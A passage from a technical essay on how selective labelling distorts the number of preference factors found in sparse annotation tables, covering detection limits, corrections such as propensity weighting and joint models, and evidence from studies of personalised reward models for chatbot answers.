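The most common approach in machine learning is to hide some labels, fit models with different numbers of factors to the rest, and choose the model that best predicts the hidden labels. This requires no formula for the noise and penalises factors that fit only noise. A more elaborate version hides a rectangular block of the table and predicts it from the remaining rows and columns, but it needs nearly full blocks, which sparse annotation tables rarely contain.

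Held-out prediction measures whether a factor is useful, which is a stricter test than whether it exists. A weak factor has poorly estimated loadings and positions, and its errors can outweigh its benefit. In large tables with random gaps, adding a factor without shrinking it lowers the expected error only if

s > (1 + γ)/2 + √(((1 + γ)/2)² + 3γ)

In the 60,000-label project this is 3.5, three times the detection limit. It corresponds to a factor that moves labels by 0.30 points. Factors that move labels by 0.17 to 0.30 points are detectable, but including them makes predictions worse. If the analyst shrinks each factor according to its reliability, weaker factors can improve predictions too.

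However, shrinkage makes the factors harder to count. *Leveraging Shared Factor Structures for Enhanced Matrix Completion with Nonconvex Penalty Regularization* (A, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that estimates based on the nuclear norm tend to have too high a rank. A penalty strong enough to remove every noise factor also shrinks the real ones, so an analyst who tunes it for prediction will usually choose a weaker penalty and keep some noise factors. A and colleagues use nonconvex penalties, which shrink large singular values less. They prove that the resulting count is correct with high probability over a wide range of penalty strengths, but they too assume that the mask is independent of the labels given the model's parameters.

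### How selective gaps distort the counts

The proofs differ in how much selection they allow. Ipsen and Hansen's formula and MATE both assume that which labels are missing is unrelated to opinions. Chen and Li only require the mask and the labels to be independent given everyone's positions and the items' loadings. Annotators may therefore choose items according to their values, as long as the propensities don't become too small, but their decision to submit a label may not depend on the label itself.

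In the earlier example of two opposed camps, members label their own side's items +1 and the other side's −1, and 95% of their labels are on own-side items. After zero-filling and subtracting the averages, this real division appears at its full size of one point. But if everyone agreed with every item, the same mask would still produce a factor of 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9 points. An eigenvalue threshold would count one factor in both cases, so the count does not show whether people disagree.

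Filling the gaps with each item's average removes the false factor but nearly removes the real one too. If a share h of labels falls on own-side items, the division between the camps shrinks to 4h(1 − h) points, which is 0.19 at 95% and 0.15 at 96%. With one point of noise, the detection limit is 0.17, so the division is barely detectable at 95% and undetectable at 96%. An analyst could then conclude that no value dimension separates two completely opposed camps.

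When people's decision to submit a label depends on what the label would be, every method is biased toward counting an extra dimension. On the fact-checking platform described earlier, volunteers agreed about the notes, but their choice of which ratings to submit produced a partisan gap of half a point on either side of the average. In the 60,000-label project, a factor of that size would be well above the limits for both detection and prediction. It would improve Chen and Li's first term by about 60,000 × 0.25 = 15,000, more than twice the penalty. It would also improve predictions of held-out labels from the same volunteers.

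### Shuffling labels without moving the gaps

A small change to parallel analysis makes it useful for sparse tables. The analyst shuffles each item's labels only among the annotators who labelled it, rather than across the whole column, so the mask stays unchanged. After each shuffle, the analyst subtracts the averages and fills any gaps as in the original table. The analyst counts a factor only if it is stronger than the factors that the mask produces with shuffled labels.

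In the example where everyone agrees, all the labels are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. The false factor is just as strong in every shuffled table, so the test rejects it. The test thus identifies factors that come from filling the gaps.

The shuffling test doesn't identify false factors in the submitted labels. On the fact-checking platform, shuffling would mix the two parties' labels and remove the gap between them, so the original factor would look significant. The test can also confirm the wrong number of real factors. In the earlier public spending example, mean-filling split a single dimension into separate ones for housing and health, and both would exceed the shuffled values in a large table.

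Shuffling also fails to reveal hidden dimensions. In the small table at the beginning, only Ana and Ben labelled the blunt answer and only Carla and Dev labelled the hedged one, so shuffling can only swap labels between people on the same side. In PRISM, each answer normally has one label, so there would be nothing to shuffle.

### Comparing the labels with the mask

Analysts can also fit a factor model to the mask. A logistic model estimates the log-odds that each annotator labels each item, and subtracting the row and column averages from these log-odds removes differences in annotator activity and item popularity. Analysts can then check whether the mask's factors involve the same patterns across items as the factors learned from the labels.

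The analyst should compare the two subspaces rather than individual axes, because the axes within each set can rotate freely. This means finding the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the largest cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction. For two unrelated sets of five factors over 2,000 items, the largest cosine would be about 0.1 by chance. The analyst should fit the label factors to the labelled cells only, since filling in the unlabelled cells would put the mask's pattern into both sets.

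A and colleagues build this comparison into a model in which some item factors influence both the ratings and the chance of a rating, while others influence only one. In the MovieLens-100k film ratings, they report a high correlation between the space of factors that influence ratings and the space of factors that influence whether a film is rated. They also report that using the shared structure improves prediction accuracy by 24% over existing methods. These results go further than Ma and Chen's finding of blocks in the same mask, which involved no ratings, and suggest that whatever leads people to watch and rate certain films is related to how they rate them.

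But a shared direction can have several explanations. People may choose items according to a real value, the selection may have created the factor, or a topic may affect both selection and ratings. A and colleagues mention that blockbusters might receive both more ratings and higher ones. The comparison can identify factors that need further testing, but it can't show which are false.

A lack of overlap doesn't rule out selection as the cause of a factor either. On the fact-checking platform, selection had created the entire partisan factor, yet the mask contained no partisan pattern. In the small table, by contrast, the mask contained a division that the labels didn't.

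### Recounting on randomly assigned items

The most informative check is to compare the labels people chose to give with labels on randomly assigned items. If a factor appears only in the voluntary labels, selection is a likely explanation. The assigned labels can also reveal a dimension missing from the voluntary ones, because people have to label items they would normally avoid.

A set of labels on randomly assigned items is usually small, which raises the detection limit. If 6,000 of the project's 60,000 labels are of this kind, the limit for those labels is √3,000,000 / 6,000 = 29% of the noise variance per item, or 0.54 points. Most factors would disappear from the recount even if they were real. Collecting all 6,000 labels on 200 randomly chosen items would lower the limit to about 0.30 points, but would test the factors only on those items. For a fair comparison, the analyst should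 reduce the self-selected labels to the same number and the same items before counting their factors.

Testing a particular factor takes much less data than finding one. Suppose the self-selected labels suggest a factor on which items load positively or negatively, with loadings of equal size. If the factor is real, an annotator's assigned labels on two items should deviate from the item averages in the same direction when the loadings have the same sign, and in opposite directions otherwise. Four assigned labels from each of 1,500 people give 9,000 such pairs. If the item averages are known, the mean product of two deviations has a standard error of about 0.01, so the test could detect a factor with loadings of 0.15 points. But it only works for dimensions that the analyst already suspects.

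An analyst could do a full recount of the factors with the Yahoo! data. The 5,400 listeners in the main comparison each rated ten assigned songs, giving 54,000 labels on 1,000 songs. Factors that account for more than 4.3% of the noise variance per song should be detectable in these ratings. The analyst could then compare them with the factors found in the same listeners' ratings of songs they chose themselves.

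Random assignment doesn't help if volunteers can still decline. If they skipped assigned notes whenever an honest rating would hurt their party, the false partisan factor would reappear. The recount also can't include people who never joined the project.

### One factor or 200 in Community Notes

The number of factors used for Community Notes ranges from one to 200, depending on the purpose. X's designers chose one to avoid overfitting, but they expected to use more as the number of contributors grew, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. That study used 200, and Andreou and Sirivianos used two.

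The 200-factor model was fitted to 34.6 million ratings by 406,181 raters on 372,980 notes. With 200 numbers for every rater and every note, plus the averages, it had about 157 million parameters, or 4.5 for each rating. The study also left out the usual regularization penalties. It reports a weighted F1 score of 0.962, where 1 is perfect, on the same ratings used to fit the model. A model with this many parameters could score that high even if people differed on only one or two dimensions.

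The study was designed to measure in detail how similarly two people rate notes. It didn't claim to have found 200 values, and it explicitly did not aim to generalise beyond the dataset. It compared pairs of raters who had at least five notes in common. Their similarity averaged 0.136 when they had given a note the same rating and −0.097 when they had given opposite ratings. Some of this difference is automatic, because the model had learned the similarities from the same ratings. The similarities also formed two clusters, which would be consistent with a single strong division among raters.

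Noise is no longer a strong reason to keep only one factor. If raters had picked notes at random, the dataset would be large enough to detect any factor that accounts for more than 1.1% of the noise variance per note. Goyal and colleagues raise a stronger objection, which is that people don't rate a random sample of notes. Collecting more ratings selected in the same way makes a pattern caused by selection easier to detect, and detecting it raises the estimated number of dimensions whether or not it reflects a value.

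An extra factor also changes which notes X would publish. When a note's raters are at position 1 on the political factor, the model with its existing penalties attributes 17% of their unexplained approval to the note's quality. If they are also at position 1 on a second factor, that share falls to 1 / (1 + 5 × 2) = 9%. This guards against notes that only one group likes, provided the second factor reflects a real division. If the factor comes from selective rating instead, it lowers the estimated quality of notes whose supporters have nothing in common except which ratings they submit.

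## Can the distortion be corrected after the labels are collected?

Corrections for selective labelling either model how annotators chose which items to label or rely on features of their opinions that don't depend on that choice. Both replace the assumption that the gaps in the labels are random with a weaker one. Most can correct for selection that depends on people's values, but few can do so when it depends on the label itself.

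### Giving rare labels more weight

Suppose a factor model's prediction for a cell is off by e_ij. The analyst sees this error only if the annotator labelled the item, which happens with probability p_ij. Dividing the squared error by p_ij makes up for this, because its average over repeated masks is then

p_ij × (e_ij² / p_ij) + (1 − p_ij) × 0 = e_ij²

The weighted sum over the labelled cells is therefore an unbiased estimate of the total squared error over the complete table. Schnabel and colleagues fit a factor model by minimising this sum plus the usual penalty on positions and loadings. The argument requires positivity, meaning that every cell has a nonzero chance of being labelled, but the cells don't have to be labelled independently.

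They tested the weights on MovieLens film ratings, after filling in the missing ratings so that they knew every value. They then revealed 5% of the cells, with high ratings more likely to appear. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging the errors over only the visible cells gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. With the correct weights, the estimates were 0.102 and 0.026.

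Weighting held-out errors also helps choose the factors. In the earlier example of politics and tone, it gives both factors an error of 0.5, as in the complete table, so the political factor loses its false advantage.

But the weights also increase the variance. In the small table, Ana and Ben each had a 90% chance of labelling the blunt answer, and Carla and Dev each had a 10% chance. The true average is 3. With only Ana's 4 and Ben's 5, the weighted estimate is (4/0.9 + 5/0.9) / 4 = 2.5. If Carla had added her 2, the estimate would have been 7.5, which is above the top of the scale. The estimates are right only when averaged over many masks. Schnabel and colleagues also consider dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells, which keeps the estimate within the range of the labels. The estimate would then be 4.5 without Carla's label and 2.45 with it. This version has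 a small bias but often a lower variance.

The effect on a larger project depends on how much the weights vary. A cell with squared error δ and weight w adds δ²(w − 1) to the variance of the sum, which is δ² for a weight of 2 and 19δ² for a weight of 20. If half of the cells have each weight, 9% of the labels carry half of the total weight. For errors of similar size, the labels are worth

(Σw)² / Σw²

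equally weighted ones, which here is a third of their number. A project with 60,000 such labels would have the precision of one with about 20,000.

The same formula can be used to estimate whether weighting can recover a hidden dimension. In the example of two opposed camps, a share h of the labels fell on own-side items, and the variance left for detecting the disagreement was 4h(1 − h). Correct weights restore this variance to 1, but they reduce the effective number of labels to 4h(1 − h) times the original. When h is 95%, the 60,000 labels are equivalent to only 11,400. With one point of noise, a factor would then have to move labels by about 0.39 points to be detectable, instead of 0.17. The camps differ by a full point, so an analyst with the right weights should find the division.

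Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests that overestimating small propensities may help, because it reduces the estimate's variance in exchange for some bias. In this example, halving the largest weights raises the effective sample size from about 11,400 labels to about 22,300. The variance left to show the disagreement is then 0.89, still far above the unweighted 0.19.

Weights based on p_ij alone can't correct selection that depends on the label. On the fact-checking platform described earlier, every volunteer had the same chance of rating every note, so all the weights are equal and weighting doesn't remove the false partisan factor.

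### Estimating the propensities

When labels are voluntary, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues' methods include a logistic regression on known traits of people and items. They used it on the Coat dataset, for which 290 online workers each rated 24 coats they had looked at while shopping and 16 drawn at random. The traits included age group, interest in fashion and type of coat. The regression corrects for selection only as far as the recorded traits explain it.

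Their other method estimates how the chance of a label depends on its value r, using Bayes' rule:

P(labelled | r) = P(r | labelled) × P(labelled) / P(r)

The first two terms on the right come from the voluntary labels, but P(r), the share of all cells with the value r, requires a small random sample. For the Yahoo! songs, this sample was 5% of the randomly assigned ratings, or about 2,700. The method allows the label to influence selection but assumes that the influence is the same for everyone. On the fact-checking platform, high ratings are more likely to appear for half of the combinations of rater and note, and low ratings for the other half, so the pooled curve is nearly flat. In a numerical calculation, the resulting weights reduce the false partisan effect only from 0.5 to 0.41 points.

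On the remaining assigned ratings in the Yahoo! data, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. For Coat, it fell from 1.202 to 1.093. These improvements in prediction may have little to do with preference factors. If the unweighted model's predictions for the Yahoo! songs were 0.95 stars too high on average, lowering all of them by that constant would produce the whole Yahoo! improvement without changing any factor.

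Ma and Chen estimate the propensities from the mask alone. They assume that the table of log-odds of labelling has a small nuclear norm, as it would if a few kinds of people favoured a few kinds of items. They choose the table that makes the observed mask most likely, subject to this limit and a cap on the largest entry. They then use the estimated propensities as weights.

Their theorem bounds the average squared error of the estimated propensities, and the bound shrinks as the table grows. For the 60,000-label project, the bound is too loose to be useful. Even if every propensity were 2%, it would be about 2.0, and the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1.

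A limit on the nuclear norm also pulls the log-odds towards zero, and so pulls the propensities towards 50%, which is far too high for a table that is 2% full. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* therefore penalises only departures from the average log-odds. It then refits these departures with a tighter limit, so that no weight becomes extreme. The paper reports that this works better, in theory and in practice, than trimming the weights afterwards.

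The evidence for mask-based weights is mixed. On Coat, Ma and Chen's weights reduced one factor model's mean squared error from 1.064 to 0.998, barely changed another's (1.000 to 0.999), and raised a third's from 1.168 to 1.471. Weights from a logistic regression made the second model slightly worse, although Schnabel and colleagues found that such weights helped on the same dataset. The choice of factor model and its tuning evidently matter at least as much as the weights. Ma and Chen also report improvements on MovieLens, but users chose which films to rate in both the training and test sets, so these results don't show that the model better predicts opinions of films they avoided.

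In Bhattacharya and Chatterjee's model, a cell with true value m has probability f(m) of being seen. If the analyst fills the gaps with zeros, the expected value of a cell is f(m) × m, and the expected value of its mask entry is f(m). Dividing the first by the second gives m. Their method removes the small singular values from both the filled table and the mask, then divides the cleaned table by the cleaned mask, cell by cell. In simulations with 500 × 500 tables of rank 4, the mean squared error was 0.007, compared with 0.060 for the version that assumes random gaps.

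By their formula, those simulated tables were about 47% full, and the method can fail on much sparser ones. It discards singular values below about twice the square root of the table's larger dimension, which is about 90 for 2,000 items. In the 60,000-label project, the largest singular value of an even mask with 2% coverage is only about 35, so the method would discard every singular value and fill each cell with the middle of the scale. An even mask of this size would need more than 5% coverage to exceed the threshold. The quotient of two low-rank tables may not have low rank, so an analyst who wants to count value dimensions has to factor the result again.

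The method does provide a useful check on whether the gaps are random. An analyst can group the cells by estimated value and compute the share of labelled cells in each group. If the gaps are random, the share should be the same in every group. For a collection of jokes rated by 73,421 users, the shares formed an inverted U, with middling jokes rated most often. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee call this pattern mysterious. It is roughly the opposite of the apathy effect at LaunchCast.

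### Modelling the labels and the mask together

A joint model estimates opinions and selection at the same time. Its likelihood multiplies P(y) × P(labelled | y) over the labelled cells, and for each empty cell it includes the factor

∫ P(y) × P(not labelled | y) dy

A model of how labels go missing can treat the 2.94 million empty cells in the 60,000-label project as data. Marlin and Zemel published a model in 2009 in which the chance that a rating is observed depends on its value. In 2014, Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani published a Bayesian factor model for ratings that aren't missing at random.

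A joint model can keep activity apart from opinion. Suppose a legislator's log-odds of voting on a bill are

t_i + u_j + c f_i g_j

where t_i is the legislator's general readiness to vote, u_j is the bill's tendency to attract votes, and f_i g_j is the same product of position and loading that affects how the legislator votes. Someone who is often absent gets a low t_i instead of looking like a moderate. The number c measures how far participation follows agreement, and if it isn't zero, absences also carry information about positions.

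In the small table, this would reveal the division that the labels don't show, because Ana and Ben labelled a different political answer from Carla and Dev. If c is positive, so that people label what they agree with, the two pairs are on opposite sides and the model recovers the right direction. But if c is negative, the same mask implies that each pair dislikes the answer it labelled. Both political answers could then average 5, and the four people would still have given the same eight labels. Some of the missing ratings would be above 5, but a model without a ceiling on ratings would fit equally well. The analyst's assumption about c therefore determines the direction of the recovered dimension.

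Selection on the label is even harder to identify. On the fact-checking platform, an exponential selection curve turned a true average of 3 into submitted ratings that averaged 3.5, with the same variance. A true average of 3.5 without selection produces exactly the same distribution of ratings. If the overall rate of labelling is free to vary, the mask can't separate the two explanations either. With a logistic curve, the submitted ratings would deviate slightly from a normal distribution. A joint model could use this deviation, but its answer would depend on the noise being exactly normal before selection.

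Schnabel and colleagues compared the 2014 model with a version that assumes ratings are missing at random. Modelling the selection made almost no difference. The mean squared error was 2.175 with it and 2.166 without it for the Yahoo! songs, and 1.214 and 1.220 for the coats. Marlin and Zemel's model did much better on the songs, with a published mean squared error of 1.115. The weighted factor model had a lower mean squared error (0.989) but a slightly higher average absolute error (0.810 stars against 0.770).

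### Borrowing from fully labelled blocks

The earlier idea of predicting Ana's missing label from a mixture of Ben's and Carla's is the basis of synthetic nearest neighbours, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which needs no propensities. Their 2026 version estimates one empty cell at a time:

1. Find a group of annotators who labelled the target item, and other items that they and the target annotator all labelled.
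2. Take the group's labels on the shared items and keep only the t largest singular values of this block, treating the rest as noise.
3. Regress the target annotator's labels on the group's cleaned labels, which gives each member of the group a weight.
4. Apply these weights to the group's labels on the target item.
5. If the estimate is outside the known range of the scale, move it to the nearest end.

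Suppose Eli rates two shared items 4 and 2, Fay rates them 2 and 4, and Gus rates them 5 and 1. Weights of 1.5 for Eli and −0.5 for Fay reproduce Gus's ratings. If Eli gives the target item a 3 and Fay gives it a 4, the estimate for Gus is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. This estimate uses both singular values of the block formed by Eli's and Fay's ratings of the shared items, which are 6 and 2. If the analyst kept only the larger one, treating the difference between Eli and Fay as noise, each would get a weight of 0.5 and the estimate would be 3.5. The analyst therefore has to decide how many factors the block contains before estimating Gus's missing rating.

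A block this small is also very sensitive to noise. One point of noise would produce a typical error of 2.3 points in this example, according to Agarwal and colleagues' variance formula, which includes the noise in all eight ratings. Larger blocks reduce the error but are rare in sparse tables. With five factors, the method generally needs at least five annotators and five shared items. In a randomly filled 60,000-label project, only about one empty cell in 20 would have even a fully labelled block of two annotators and two items, and a five-by-five block would practically never occur. Self-selection can create denser blocks, though often among like-minded people.

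Agarwal and colleagues simulated tables with a dense core. One design had 100 users, 100 films and five factors, and each user rated about 93% of the 21 core films. Outside the core, users rated every film in their favourite genre and no others, so many propensities were zero, meaning that the user had no chance of rating the film. About 35% of the table was filled, and the ratings had no noise. Synthetic nearest neighbours had a lower average error than two methods that correct for propensity, but its results varied more between trials.

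They also checked their 90% confidence intervals, which contained the true value close to 90% of the time. But in this test only one cell of each table was empty, and they gave the method the correct number of factors. They also supplied the correct number when they compared it with a method designed for policies that start in different places at different times. These simulations therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a sparse table with an unknown number of value dimensions.

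Correcting the distortion without propensities also takes more data. If everyone can use the same core of annotators and items, the number of labels in Agarwal and colleagues' error bound grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods take four times as many when the gaps are random.

### Comparing pairs of labels

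A, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion*, allow the label itself to influence selection without assuming a particular curve. Each cell has an underlying preference m_ij, and the probability of a label x is proportional to exp(x m_ij + f(x)), where f is unknown. The chance that the annotator submits the label is

a_ij × π(x)

The constant a_ij can differ from cell to cell in any way, so people may choose items according to their values. The unknown function π describes how the label affects its own chance of appearing and must be the same in every cell.

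Now take two labelled cells with values x and x′ and preferences m and m′. If an analyst knew the two values but not which cell each belonged to, the probability of the arrangement that occurred would be

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − x′)(m − m′)))

Swapping the two values leaves the product of the constants a_ij and the functions f and π unchanged, so these terms cancel. The method estimates a table of preferences that has a small nuclear norm and makes the observed arrangements likely. The 60,000-label project has about 1.8 billion pairs of labels, but A and colleagues compare only labels from the same person or on the same item, which leaves about 2 million pairs.

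If everyone prefers to submit strong opinions, as at LaunchCast, π has a U shape and the method corrects for it. A joint model by Sportisse and colleagues would need the right curve for π in advance, and A and colleagues criticise it for failing when the curve is wrong. But the method does not remove the false partisan factor on the fact-checking platform, because π differs there between notes that help a volunteer's party and notes that hurt it. The method therefore estimates m_ij + α_ij, the preference plus the selection strength, and its estimates show a partisan division where none exists.

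Datasets in which annotators choose between two answers have a further selection problem, because a comparison exists only if the annotator considered both. If people consider items j and k independently, with probabilities q_j and q_k, the analyst can weight the comparison by 1/(q_j q_k). Two items with probabilities of 50% and 10% get a weight of 20, and two items at 10% get a weight of 100. These weights correct for how often people consider each item overall, but not for how that depends on their values. In the small table, one side usually labels a given political answer and the other rarely does, but every political answer has an average probability of 50%, so all comparisons between these answers get the same weight.

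### Accurate cells and accurate factors

The table lists the kinds of selection that each correction allows and the kind of error that the results above concern.

| Correction | Selection it allows | Results concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from known traits (Schnabel and colleagues) | Follows recorded traits | Error on randomly assigned ratings |
| Weights from rating values (Schnabel and colleagues) | Follows the label, in the same way for everyone | Error on randomly assigned ratings |
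| Weights from the mask (Ma and Chen; *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*) | Follows hidden factors | Error in propensities and cells |
| Division of cleaned tables (Bhattacharya and Chatterjee) | Follows the cell's true value | Error in simulated cells |
| Joint models | Follows factors or the label, as the model specifies | Error on randomly assigned ratings |
| Synthetic nearest neighbours (Agarwal and colleagues) | Follows factors, even with zero propensities | Error in single cells; coverage of intervals |
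| Pairwise comparison (A and colleagues) | Follows factors and the label, if the label's effect is the same everywhere | Error over the whole table |

None of these results measures how well a method recovers the factors or their number, but the error per cell limits how wrong the factors' sizes can be. If a completed table has a typical error of d points per cell, each of its singular values differs from the true one by at most d√(mn). A factor that moves labels by g points has a singular value of g√(mn). So a factor that moves labels by more than d points can't disappear from the completed table, and a spurious factor can't move them by more than d points.

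With a typical error of half a point, the strong political division in the small table would still appear, but an analyst couldn't rule out that a factor of 0.4 points is false or that a real one of the same size is missing. This guarantee requires the error over all cells, including those that people avoid, so the error on held-out voluntary labels can't be used instead. Even the Yahoo! figures can't be used directly, because they include the listeners' inconsistency as well as the model's mistakes.

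### Varying the assumed selection

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes how strongly people select their labels, rather than estimating it, and corrects the labels accordingly. The analyst then repeats the correction with stronger assumed selection until a dimension disappears.

Under the earlier formula, selection of strength α shifts submitted labels by σ²α. In the worst case for a learned factor, α is positive wherever the factor raises labels and negative wherever it lowers them, so selection exaggerates the factor's effect. The analyst can correct for this by reducing the size of each factor's effect by σ²|α|, then counting the factors that are still large enough to detect.

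Suppose the labels contain a political factor of one point and a brevity factor of 0.3 points, with one point of noise. Selection alone could produce the brevity factor if α were 0.3, which means that people are 1.35 times as likely to submit a label for each point it moves in the favoured direction. The political factor would require α = 1, or a ratio of 2.7 per point. If the noise were only half a point, even the brevity factor would require a ratio of 3.3. This kind of selection has less effect on consistent annotators' labels because they vary less from one occasion to the next.

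The LaunchCast questionnaire gives a rough idea of which selection strengths are realistic. Participants were 2.6 times as likely to say they very often rated songs they loved as to say the same of songs they felt neutral about, or about 1.6 times per step on the scale. Selection of that strength could produce the brevity factor but not the political one. The comparison is loose because a false factor requires different people to favour different labels, whereas listeners of all tastes preferred to rate songs they loved.

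The analysis should also check whether selection has cancelled out a real disagreement. If people withheld the labels that would show a division, a factor that is absent from the submitted labels could still shift the complete labels by σ²α. The analyst has to specify which division to look for, and the pattern in the mask is a reasonable candidate.

For yes-or-no labels, a limit on how strongly selection favours one answer puts bounds on the true rate of agreement. In the earlier example, where two possible tables fit the same labels, 75% of the labels each camp submitted on each statement were "agree". If people who agree are between half and twice as likely to submit a label as people who disagree, true agreement must be between 60% and 86%. This excludes the table in which each camp agrees with the other's statement 50% of the time, because people who agree would have to be three times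 as likely to submit a label. Without any limit, the range was 30% to 90%.

The limit of two is an assumption that the submitted labels can't test, but every correction in the table above also relies on an untestable assumption. A sensitivity analysis at least shows how much selection it would take to overturn a finding, so readers who disagree about the likely strength of selection can draw their own conclusions. However, it would be misleading to call a dimension robust because it held up across a range that the analyst picked for convenience.

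A small random sample can replace some of this judgement with evidence. The 2,700 ratings that Schnabel and colleagues set aside give the share of each star rating to within about one percentage point, but these shares can correct only selection that is the same for everyone. The analyst would test the false partisan factor by comparing its effect in the voluntary labels with its effect in the random ones. If positions, loadings and averages were known and the noise were one point, 2,700 random labels would measure this effect with a standard error of 0.02 points, easily small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.5 from zero.

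A model can also learn from selective and random labels together. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes a method called CausE, which factors a large selective table and a small unbiased one at the same time and penalises differences between the two sets of factors. A strong penalty lets the large table dominate and distort both sets, while a weak one leaves the small table's factors to be estimated almost entirely from its own labels. An analyst could choose the penalty that best predicts random labels held back from the fitting, provided that people don't decline to label the random items.

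## What have studies of AI preference data found?

Several studies have fitted preference factors to people's choices between chatbot answers, and most report that the factors predict those choices better than one reward model for everyone. The gains are often large for simulated users but small or disputed for real people. In the most direct test, the personal part of the model added nothing measurable.

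### Gains over a single reward model

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. The first, PersonalLLM, contains simulated users who each weigh the scores of ten existing reward models differently, so their preferences vary along at most ten dimensions. In the second, 40 workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. In the third, PRISM, participants rated chatbot answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a smaller language model and added its own method. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

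| Dataset | Single model, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Single model, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues | Variational method, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 examples per worker | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

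LoRe's original gain of 8.5 points on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that each person had fewer than four comparisons on average for fitting their weights. Bose and colleagues chose the number of basis directions by cross-validation, from values between 2 and 50, but don't report the result. Even with five directions, each person has four free weights, and four choices between two answers give little information about four weights. The gain disappeared in Lee and colleagues' rerun.

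The variational method represents each person as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a point, so that it can be less certain about someone with few labels. It also has a distribution for each basis reward, and a person's weights depend on how close their distribution is to each of these. Lee and colleagues illustrate the method on PRISM with eight basis rewards. If μ is the weighted average by which the basis rewards favour one answer, and s² is their weighted variance, the predicted probability of choosing it is

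1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πs²/8)))

With μ = 1, the prediction is 73% if the basis rewards agree exactly and 65% if their variance is 4. The model's predictions are therefore closer to 50% when the basis rewards conflict.

This caution may account for much of the method's 1.7-point gain on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model with the ordinary loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single reward model's accuracy. More cautious training could improve predictions even if everyone had the same preferences. All the ablations in that comparison keep personal weights, so they can't show how much the differences between people contribute.

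### A formatting error in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found that it stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a list. The rejected answer therefore reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it, and a reward model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it.

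With both answers in the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. All its basis directions had converged on the formatting difference. This spurious dimension came from processing rather than from gaps in the labels, much like the false groups of cells that a sequencing instrument produced in the study by Hicks and colleagues. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected an error in the code, which used a column from an internal layer of the network instead of the pretrained model's reward direction.

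It isn't clear how the formatting error produced the published results. Bose and colleagues' April 2025 paper reports 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, not 98%. A single reward model should also have benefited from the punctuation, but it scored only 62.5%. According to private correspondence between the two teams, the error did affect the published accuracies. Eldagla and colleagues don't name the dataset on which accuracy fell to 0.59, though the pretrained model scored 0.59 on PRISM and 0.64 on Community Alignment. Without a corrected result, the 71.0% is not good evidence for shared value dimensions.

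### Simulated labels for real people

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduce a similar method, PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They report that using more than six factors brought little improvement on PRISM. However, the labels came from GPT-4o, not from PRISM's participants. The method needs overlap between participants, and the original data have practically none.

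One study used GPT-4o to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, based on the profiles of 1,500 participants. For each of 2,262 pairs of answers, the study drew 50 participants at random. This produced about 110,000 simulated labels, which cover about 3% of all possible combinations of participant and pair. Two simulated participants can be expected to share an average of 2.5 pairs. Because the missing labels are random by design, this dataset can't show how selective labelling affects the factors.

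Shenfeld and colleagues also selected controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. This makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary conversations. The six factors therefore describe how GPT-4o expects people with certain profiles to disagree about answers written to divide them. The researchers cite earlier work in which such simulated judgements correlated highly with human ones, but an overall correlation doesn't show that the simulated people differ along the same dimensions as real ones.

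On these data, PReF achieved a 10–15% higher area under the ROC curve than a single reward model when it had fewer than ten answers from a new user. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In a second dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for formal or concise answers. PReF used eight factors on this dataset, and some matched the traits that Shenfeld and colleagues had assigned.

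They then tested the factors from this second dataset on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. They used 15 comparisons to learn each volunteer's weights. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4–76.6%). The personalised answers were revisions of the standard ones, and some revisions may have appealed to everyone. Showing each volunteer some answers personalised for another volunteer would have separated this general appeal from personal fit.

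Asking GPT-4o for the missing labels is a form of imputation. The 2023 paper *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* found that filling in labels annotators had not given changed the distribution of labels and tended to harm prediction. For example, suppose 60 of 100 annotators would call a comment offensive, but only five have labelled it, three of them as offensive. If the imputation method can't distinguish between the other 95 and gives them all the more common label, 98 of the 100 labels will be "offensive". A model trained on those labels would learn that people hardly disagree. GPT-4o might instead overstate disagreement if it exaggerates how far people's profiles determine their preferences.

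### Pooled and anonymous choices

Some methods look for dimensions without using information about who made each choice. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) analyses 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. GPT-4o inferred the reasons for each choice, which gave 4,469 distinct phrases, and then grouped these into 230 categories. The 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the choices form the "canonical basis".

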